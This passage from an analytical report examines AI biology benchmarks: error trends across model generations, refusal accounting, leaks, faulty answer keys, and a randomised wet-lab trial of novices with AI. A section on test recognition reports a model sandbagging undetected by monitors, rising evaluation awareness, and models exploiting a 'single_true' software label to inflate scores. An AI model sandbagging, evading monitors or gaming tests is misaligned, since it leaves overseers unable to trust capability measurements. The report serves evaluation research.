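| LifeSciBench | 36.1% | Tasks with at least 70% of the credit | None |
| LabBench | 40.8% | Criteria based on what a laboratory decided | None |

The oldest models got the highest score, so the use of newer models in some tests can't explain the pattern. UK AISI tested no models released after October 2025, while BenchBench-Protocol included Claude Opus 5 and LabBench included GPT-6 Astra.

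Some of the difference between reported results comes from how they are presented. The two LifeSciBench rows describe the same answers from the same model. Similarly, if experts had scored 44% on BenchBench-Protocol, Benchling could have described Opus 5 as 35% better than experts, even though it failed to earn 41% of the credit. The choice of judge matters less, if the six-point difference between Terra and Opus 5 is typical.

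The tasks themselves probably matter most. A model that writes a protocol from scratch can follow whichever well-documented route it handles best, and UK AISI counts the result as feasible if nothing essential is missing. When adapting a protocol, the model has to fit its answer to the existing steps and equipment, and it earns credit for choosing the option a particular scientist chose. Scores also vary by type of task within a single test, where the marking rules stay the same. LabBench's agents did more than twice as well at identifying things as at choosing between them, and GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of LifeSciBench's tasks on relating laboratory evidence to patients, nearly twice its rate on design tasks.

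## How far measured error has fallen between model generations

Scores show whether models are getting better only if successive models answer the same questions under the same conditions and are marked in the same way. Few published series come close to this, and their results disagree. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), error has fallen by about 30% since o3. On OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores about the same as the median expert did in 2024.

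Error here is the share of questions a model fails, or 100% minus its score. If error falls from *e*₁ to *e*₂, then

relative cut = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / *e*₁

A rise in score from 90% to 95% halves the error, while a rise from 40% to 45% removes only one wrong answer in twelve. Error is more useful than score to someone who has to deal with the wrong answers, but small changes in score can shift it sharply when a model is near full marks. If a model misses only ten questions, two more lucky guesses would cut its error by a fifth.

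### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best series comes from SecureBio, which runs the test on new models before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 61% for that model. The scores for the two models before it appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and GPT-5.6 card. The Grok scores come from the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

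| Model | Tested by | Score | Error | Cut since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | SecureBio | 43.8% | 56.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | 57.8% | 42.2% | 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | about 61% | about 39% | 31% |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 65.5% | 34.5% | 39% |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | 67.4% | 32.6% | 42% |

The 31% cut in error took about 19 months. The 31% figure may be slightly too high, because SecureBio now leaves refused questions out of its scores. If o3's original score counted any refusals as wrong, it understated o3's accuracy.

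The 42% cut to Grok 4.6 is less certain. SpaceXAI reports the model's accuracy but not the number of questions, the answer format or how refusals were treated, and the VCT exists in several formats. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a page that collects published scores, lists Grok 4.1 Thinking at 61%, level with the much later GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet a chart SecureBio published in December 2026 has GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at the top, so either the chart omits the Grok models or they do worse when SecureBio runs the test. Within the Grok series, error fell from 39.0% to 32.6% between versions 4.1 and 4.6, a cut of 16%. The improvement from 4.5 to 4.6 amounts to about six questions if SpaceXAI used all 322.

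Claude models have improved at a similar pace to OpenAI's. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, and TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. If Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 60%, as its position on SecureBio's chart suggests, Claude's error rate has fallen by roughly 40% in two years.

All-or-nothing scoring makes these cuts look smaller than they would be if each statement were scored separately. If each question has six independent statements, as in the earlier illustration, o3's score of 43.8% corresponds to an error rate of about 13% per statement and GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% to about 8%, a cut of nearly 40%.

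Better image recognition may explain part of the gain. Two thirds of the VCT's questions include an image, and models have become much better at reading laboratory photographs since 2024. A model that can now recognize dead cells in a picture will answer more questions correctly without having learned more about why cells die. Separate scores for questions with and without images would help show how much of the gain comes from this.

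The VCT also gives the most favourable results of SecureBio's tests. In December 2025 Cai showed a chart with scores rising on every biology test SecureBio tracked, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes record scores on three of its four knowledge tests. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge. It scored 61.6% against 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its error was 19% higher. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but scored lower on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology. SecureBio calls the overall result mixed and sees no distinct step change in biological ability.

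### A change of questions in the middle of a series

OpenAI runs SecureBio's virology questions itself, but its scores aren't directly comparable because the number of questions changed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on 350 questions in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on 322 in September. GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 194 questions correctly. If those included all 28 dropped questions, it would have scored 52% on the shorter set. If they included none, it would have scored 60%. GPT-6 Astra could therefore be modestly better or modestly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on these questions.

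The virologists' average score on these questions has changed even more, from 40% in OpenAI's 2025 card for the gpt-oss models to 22.1% in the 2026 cards. The older figure probably came from an easier format, because OpenAI now follows SecureBio's preferred all-or-nothing scoring, according to the newer cards, and that lowers everyone's marks. Comparing an old model score with a new one would therefore understate the progress.

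Other developers' reports have similar breaks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that the reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both used an early variant of the VCT with slightly different questions. Google gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline without the intervals.

### ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and TroubleshootingBench

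On multiple-choice ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 81% in September 2024, and the LabCompiler researchers measured 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol two years later. Error fell by about a tenth, from 19% to 17%, or about two questions in 108. The comparison is rough because OpenAI scored o1-preview on its most common answer in 32 attempts.

The open-ended version shows little sign of progress either. OpenAI reported scores of 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Error rose from 56.5% to 58.6%, although a difference of about two questions means very little. Both models score far below the 80th-percentile expert's 54%. In late 2024, o1-preview scored somewhere below 42% on these questions, so OpenAI's models have improved since then, perhaps by a fair amount, but they still don't score clearly above the median expert.

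SpaceXAI reports very different scores under the same name. On what it calls open-ended ProtocolQA, Grok 4.5 scored 87.0% and Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%. These scores match 94 and 86 correct answers out of 108, so SpaceXAI probably used the same questions as OpenAI. But they would mean that Grok 4.5 makes less than a quarter as many mistakes as GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to believe because the two models are much closer on virology.

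The tasks probably differ. SpaceXAI asks for the single most important mistake in the protocol, while OpenAI asks how to fix the procedure, and models are often better at naming an error than at repairing it. SpaceXAI's marking may also be more generous. Neither company publishes enough detail to separate the two explanations, but the gap shows how much changing the prompt or grader partway through a series could shift the measured error, which could hide a real fall or create the appearance of one.

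Grok's errors on this test rose from 14 to 22, though chance alone could produce a gap of that size on a test this short. Over the same period, its score on multiple-choice questions about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning rose from 71.1% to 80.7%, cutting its error rate by a third.

Error fell least on BioLP-bench, from 64% to 63%. o1-preview scored 36% in 2024, and LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench* lists Grok 4.1 Thinking at 37.0%. The models come from different companies and a model grades the answers, so the real change could be several points in either direction. The Grok results stop there because SpaceXAI left BioLP-bench out of the Grok 4.6 model card.

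Error on TroubleshootingBench fell, then levelled off. When OpenAI launched the test in August 2025, every model's error was above 63.6%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, an error of 52.0%, which is at least 18% lower than that of any model at launch. But GPT-5.5 had already scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra reached only 48.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows no breakthrough. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that results on the biology tests for OpenAI's High capability level regressed slightly.

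### Refused questions

A refusal is neither a right answer nor a wrong one, and testers treat it in three ways. Let *c* be the share of questions a model answers correctly and *r* the share it refuses. Its score is then

- *c*, if refusals count as wrong
- *c* / (1 − *r*), if the tester leaves them out
- *c* + *r*, if refusals count as right

OpenAI publishes the first and third figures for GPT-6 Astra and presents the third as an upper limit on what the model could do. SecureBio uses the second figure. The middle column below follows from the other two columns.

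| GPT-6 Astra | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

When models refuse more often, the first method hides a fall in error and the third exaggerates it. Both effects occurred here, as GPT-6 Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes most of the large jump in the model's adjusted scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

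The tacit-knowledge test is the best example because OpenAI has also published both figures for an older model, GPT-5.4, which scored 65% with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with refusals counted as right. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, error rose from 35% to 36.7% if refusals count as wrong, but fell by 38%, from 16.2% to 10%, if they count as right. If refusals are left out, error fell by about a third, from 20% to 13.6%. But on a 60-question test that is about four fewer wrong answers, and GPT-6 Astra may have refused the harder questions.

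The best way to count refusals depends on what the reader wants to know. A refusal doesn't help the user, but it doesn't mislead her. GPT-6 Astra gave wrong advice on 36.5% of TroubleshootingBench questions, the share it neither refused nor got right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong advice on at most 52%, and on fewer if it refused some questions. Some of that improvement, possibly most of it, comes from the newer model refusing to answer.

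### Leaks, shortcuts and wrong answer keys

If the questions or answers leak into training data, error falls without any gain in skill. ProtocolQA is the most exposed because its 108 public questions have been online since July 2024. OpenAI's results are fairly good evidence that its models haven't simply memorised the answers, since a model that had would be unlikely to stay near 42% on the rewritten version. Memorisation is harder to rule out for SpaceXAI's much higher scores, though the different task could explain them.

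The VCT's questions are less widely available, but the leading companies have them. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic as saying that the labs share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing helps with comparisons between companies, but it also makes the questions more likely to end up in training data by accident. No source reports that this has happened.

A model can also exploit the way people write questions. If true statements tend to be longer or more cautious than false ones, for instance, it can pick them out without knowing any virology. SecureBio made a second version of the test, VCT-v2, to resist such shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. If shortcuts had produced much of the recent gain, the scores on VCT-v2 should have been lower. The similar scores are weaker evidence against memorised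 answers, because a revised test may keep many of the old questions.

Wrong answer keys mostly work in the opposite direction and hide improvement. Suppose a share *w* of the keys is wrong and a model never matches a wrong key. If its true error on the sound questions is *e*, its measured error is

*w* + (1 − *w*)*e*

Wrong answer keys matter little while error is high. If 5% of the VCT's keys were wrong, the true reduction in error from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 34% instead of the measured 31%. Wrong keys matter more on multiple-choice ProtocolQA, where models miss fewer than one question in five. If 10% of its keys were wrong, the measured fall from 19% to 17% would really be from 10% to about 8%, which is twice as large in relative terms. Wrong keys could therefore partly explain why error on that test has barely fallen, although nobody has published an audit that would show it.

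A faulty answer key can also let a newer model's score rise for the wrong reason. OpenAI retired a DNA design test partly because it graded designs against another model's predictions instead of laboratory results. A newer model might improve its score by reproducing that model's mistakes. The same could happen wherever language models write the "correct" answers, as they did for some of the protocol sets used to test error detection.

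### Tools, thinking time and missing safeguards

Web search and longer reasoning both reduce measured error. Users with the same tools benefit from that reduction, but it doesn't show that the underlying model knows more. The gain from tools on ProtocolQA2 was larger than most differences between model generations on the older tests. SpaceXAI ran both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 at high thinking effort, so at least that comparison is fair. OpenAI now publishes estimated running costs with its scores, which helps readers tell whether a newer model did better or just worked for longer. Differences in how models are run are becoming harder to control for. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a model that can run as a single agent or as several, and a score from several agents would not be comparable with one from an older model running alone.

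Developers also test different versions of their models. SpaceXAI ran its biology tests without production safeguards, and SecureBio tested OpenAI's models with the filters for biological content switched off. If an older score comes from the public version and a newer one from an unrestricted version, error will seem to fall even if the newer model is no more capable.

The effect of refusals on scores varies. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested with filters off refused 2.1% of the requests in one high-risk test, where earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Removing the safeguards doesn't always raise scores. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35. SecureBio's VCT scores for GPT-6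 Astra came from a version that could still refuse, so they probably understate how an unrestricted version would score.

The series therefore measures what models can do, but it is a poor guide to what the public gets from them. SecureBio says its scores describe the questions a model answered, not the help available under production safeguards. A member of the public might get less help with virology from GPT-6.2 Astra than from o3, even though the newer model is more capable.

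### Models that recognise a test

If a model realises that it is taking a dangerous-capability test and deliberately answers badly, which researchers call sandbagging, its measured error will be higher than its true error. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors noticing. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising when it was under evaluation, and its High-level biology scores slipped. Mowshowitz says this combination worries him, though more because of his general concern about sandbagging than because of these scores.

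Short tests and rising refusals could explain the drop in scores, although it is reasonable to suspect sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra also gained about three points on the VCT when SecureBio tested it, and a model hiding its knowledge of dangerous biology would be expected to do badly on that test. The gain is evidence against general sandbagging, but it doesn't rule out a more selective kind.

A model can also score higher by working out how a test is built. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to choose among five candidates without being told how many were correct. Some interim versions worked out that only one was correct because a label in the test's software contained "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading transcripts, as the scores alone would have suggested only that the models were improving. It has since retired the test.

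### New tests and new scales

Two of the three public biorisk tests that Ho and Berg examined in 2025 were already largely saturated; the VCT was the exception. Saturation is visible in the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% and Grok 4.6 scored 90.0%. These scores are too close to show which model has more biology knowledge.

OpenAI uses "saturated" more loosely. It is considering retiring both TroubleshootingBench and its tacit-knowledge test as possibly saturated. For TroubleshootingBench that is odd, since GPT-6 Astra gets fewer than half the questions right. OpenAI had noted no progress between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which it thought could be due to saturation and noise. Noise is plausible, because a single score near 48% on 156 questions has a margin of error of about eight points. Saturation near 50% would require a further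 cause, such as many answers that only the question's author could have guessed. Excluding refusals raises GPT-6 Astra's score to 57%, so any ceiling is probably higher than that.

Models have certainly passed OpenAI's threshold on the tacit-knowledge test, so another point or two no longer affects its safety decision. That is a good reason for a developer to drop the test, but it also ends the series of results for everyone who wants to know whether models still make these mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from late October, still has sections on open-ended ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench but none on the tacit-knowledge test.

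When a harder test replaces an old one, the best score can fall even as models improve. Suppose model A scores 80% on the old test and its successor, B, scores 90%. On the new test, B scores 50% and a third model, C, scores 60%. Each model is better than the last, but the best scores listed by date run 80%, 90%, 60%, which makes C look worse than both A and B. LABBench2 had this effect in 2026.

The remedy is to run at least one model on both tests and link the relative changes, much as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes. In the example, B makes half as many errors as A on one test (10% against 20%), and C makes 80% as many as B on the other (40% against 50%). C therefore has about 40% of A's error (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). This assumes that error falls at the same relative rate on easy and hard questions. The results above give little reason to trust that assumption,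 because error rates on ProtocolQA and the VCT have changed at very different speeds even though the two tests were supposed to measure related skills.

SecureBio's move from the VCT to VCT-v2 is a good example of how to change tests, because two models have scores on both. Linking LAB-Bench to LABBench2 takes more care, because the Inspect Evals version of Laurent and colleagues' test lets a tester run a model without tools, with tools, or as an agent in its own computing environment. The link is valid only if the tester uses the same setup throughout.

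Many of the newest tests also measure something other than troubleshooting. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench requires a model to develop new computational methods. The third, from Sequitur Research, is the closest to troubleshooting. The model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and has to recover from experimental mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet set a level of concern for this test.

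Bio-Probe has one clear advantage over the troubleshooting tests because its answers come from experiments, not from expert opinion about what would have happened. But none of the three can extend the old series, and the 100 routine laboratory tasks that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 can't either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol on those tasks, although GPT-6 Astra had shown no improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on open-ended ProtocolQA.

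## Whether novices in the laboratory received correct advice

In almost all the tests described so far, an expert wrote the question. A beginner at the bench has to ask her own question, judge the answer and carry it out by hand. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much AI helps under those conditions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

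Some people thought this confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. Others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, published a study of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

### 153 beginners and a laboratory

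Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to the group with AI and 76 to the group without. Everyone could use ordinary websites, including YouTube, and read forums, but nobody could ask another person for help.

The novices worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no protocols. They had to choose the materials they needed from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Earlier laboratory studies with novices, such as the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, were mostly much smaller or shorter.

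The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available in the fifth week. Active Site chose these companies' models for their high scores on tests such as ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The safety filters were off, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result.

Participants attempted five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, joining pieces of DNA into two plasmids, producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The second, third and fourth tasks made up the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code.

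### Results by task

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task, and the P values come from Hong and colleagues' paper.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 0.059 |
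| Cloning (joining DNA) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

Each P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. For the core tasks it is about 76%, so the trial gives no evidence that AI helped people finish them. The trial doesn't show that AI was useless either, because the confidence interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

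The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates Active Site observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded (79.7%), compared with 40 of 64 without (62.5%; P = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test was one-sided, meaning it checked only whether AI helped. Allowing for harm as well would double the P value to about 0.05, and with five tasks, one such result could easily be luck. But the AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so the benefit is probably real, although its size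 is uncertain.

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them and a lower one at the last step of cloning. These results overlap, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Pooling all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

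### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of core-task success | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
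| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists were furthest out, which is odd if laboratory work is as hard to pick up as scientists often say. Most of their mistake concerned the beginners, however. They expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks is a rise of 32%, though with a very wide range. On the effect of AI itself, then, the virologists may have been nearer the truth. (Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed.)

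Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small change seems about right, because the trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling.

### Recounting the cloning task

AI might have been expected to help most with cloning. Before handling any liquids, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. These choices follow from the DNA sequences and require no manual skill, so a model with enough information could in principle work them out.

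By the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, yet only 12 went on to make both plasmids. Most people seemed to have known what to do but failed to carry it out in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. A person could therefore have requested the right pieces but used the wrong ones, so the researchers checked the notebooks for what each person had used in the last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and four more had used the right pieces but the wrong method.

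| AI group, cloning task | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Failed in choosing pieces or method | 4 | 31 |
| Started the hands-on work with a sound plan | 56 | 29 |
| Failed after that | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

In the original count, 44 of the 48 failures seemed to happen at the hands-on step. In the recount, 31 of the 48 people who failed had a plan that could not have worked even if carried out perfectly. Excluding them, the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the earlier figure.

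A wrong choice in a notebook doesn't by itself prove that the advice was wrong, because the person may have ignored a good answer or forgotten to give the model the sequences it needed. But the conversations suggest that the models were also at fault. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended incorrect materials. They also found that the AI group sent in its first requests sooner than the internet group but obtained the correct materials at a similar rate.

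### Why the recount can't settle the split

The 31 people with a faulty plan might have failed at the bench even with a correct one, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues say "as high as" 41%. People who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the others, and so more likely to succeed at the bench too. With only 29 people, sampling error alone also gives a range of about 26% to 59%.

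The recount is also biased in the other direction. It uses each person's last attempt, so someone who worked on the wrong pieces for six weeks and corrected the mistake in the seventh counts as having had a sound plan. With correct advice at the start, that person would have had more time to practise.

These counts cover only the AI group. Of the 76 people in the internet group, who worked without AI, 14 made both plasmids, slightly more than in the AI group. The internet group may have chosen wrong pieces just as often, which would mean the models failed to fix a problem beginners already had, or less often, which would mean the models' bad advice did harm. Either would explain why AI brought no gain in cloning.

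Even so, the recount allows a rough estimate of how much correct advice might have helped. If all 31 people had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 13 more would have made both plasmids, raising the AI group's success rate at cloning from 16% to about 32%. If none of the 31 had the necessary skill, the rate would have stayed at 16%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

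The effect on the main result would have been smaller. Four of the 12 people who succeeded at cloning also completed the other two core tasks. If the extra 13 had done equally well, about four more people would have completed all three, making eight of 77 compared with five of 76. RNA measurement had the same counts, and its P value was 0.290. So even if everyone had received correct cloning advice, a trial of this size would probably not have produced a statistically significant result.

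### Better models and badly worded questions

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026. The older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones did not. On the cloning task, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

The generations also differed in how well they handled badly worded questions, with the mid-2025 models much less robust. This matters a great deal for beginners, who often don't know which details are important. The plasmid student might write "my tube is empty, what now?" and leave out that she kept the waste liquid. An experienced colleague would ask about it, but a model that guesses at a cause may tell her to start over unnecessarily.

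Most benchmarks can't detect whether models have become better at answering vague questions, because experts write the questions and include the details the answer depends on. Measured error on the VCT fell by about 30% between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If error on vague versions of the same questions fell from 80% to 45%, to use hypothetical figures, beginners would have seen a 44% reduction. The published scores may therefore understate how much the advice beginners receive has improved.

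The comparison covers only one part of the task, which Rodriguez and colleagues chose because they expected models to be able to help with it and because they could check the answer in the notebooks. It also involves DNA sequences, which a computer can work with without seeing the laboratory. Advice on whether cells look healthy may have improved less. Even a better answer helps only if the beginner believes it and carries it out.

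Choosing a part with a checkable answer was still sensible. One of the trial's investigators, in an essay for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists finding wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation as an unsolved problem. Many questions in such a conversation have no single correct answer, and a user may recover from an error without anyone noticing it.

### Novices with AI on written questions

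*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result with models of the same generation, but its tasks involved no laboratory work. In the study, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

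On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Expert virologists working without AI had averaged 22.1%, slightly below the novices with AI, who had no training in biology. The more than fivefold difference between the novices' scores partly reflects the test's all-or-nothing scoring. If every question had six independent statements, the novices would have judged about 81% of statements correctly with AI and 61% without it, still a large gain given that guessing would get 50%.

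AI models on their own often did better than novices using them. In SecureBio's original test, o3 scored 43.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The novices could use both models, and many would apparently have improved their scores by simply copying o3's answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't getting the best out of the models. Some may have trusted the wrong model, or rejected a correct answer because another sounded more convincing.

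The comparison with experts needs some caution because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, took the written and multiple-choice tests. Each switched between working with and without AI, so differences in ability between people matter less, but ten people is still a small sample to generalise from. A separate group of 47 people with scientific backgrounds did the coding and long-form tasks.

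Scale AI introduces the study by suggesting that a novice with AI can sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours. That is fair for answering written questions, which the study measured. Participants received each question in an expert's words and could paste it into a chatbot. UK AISI's protocol-writing study, where AI also helped people without relevant expertise, likewise gave them a well-defined task. Novices in Active Site's laboratory, however, first had to notice that something was wrong and describe it.

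### Tacit knowledge or weak models?

Several results support the view that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Seventeen people failed at cloning despite having a sound plan, so better advice on the choice of DNA could not have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people needed to see how to do things. Those who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

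The pattern across tasks fits this explanation poorly. Cell culture should have been the hardest task for a beginner without a teacher, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, but more than half of the internet group succeeded and the AI group did even better. In cloning, where AI should have been able to do much of the thinking, the AI group did no better than the internet group. Twenty-two people in the AI group also produced at least one of the two plasmids with few or no errors, so more than 12 could do the hands-on work at least once.

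Jia and colleagues describe three kinds of tacit knowledge from earlier research: knowledge that people could write down but seldom do, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team. Choosing the right DNA from a list requires none of these if the sequences are available. Jia and colleagues also argue that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills, citing the 7,500 students, some still at school, who take part each year in iGEM, the synthetic biology competition. The iGEM example is weaker support than it seems, because student teams can ask their teachers for help, while Active Site's participants couldn't ask anyone.

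Weak models therefore better explain much of the failure in cloning. The low success rates in the other tasks are harder to interpret. RNA measurement became available only in the 23rd of the 39 sessions, so lack of time may explain some of those failures. For virus production, where 18% succeeded with AI and 12% without, both explanations are possible.

How people used the models may also have mattered. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of the cells might have given a model more information than a beginner's description. METR's essay suggests that the trial may have underestimated what the models could do, because its results also depended on the users' skill at getting useful answers from them. However, people who uploaded more pictures were no more successful at cell culture. It is also hard to separate the effects of poor use from those of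 weak models, because a better model requires less skill from its user.

A new trial would show whether better advice leads to better results. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the outcome of such a trial. The median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. The forecasters answered before the recount, and 7% now looks low because, on the rough estimate above, correct cloning advice alone could have raised the 2025 group's completion rate to about 10%.

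Confirming such a modest gain would require a much larger trial. With the same one-sided test, it would need just over 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 10% from 6.6%. The 2025 trial had 153 people in all, and METR puts its cost at $1.9 million. Later trials may reveal more if they compare the groups at each step and record what the model advised and what the person then did.
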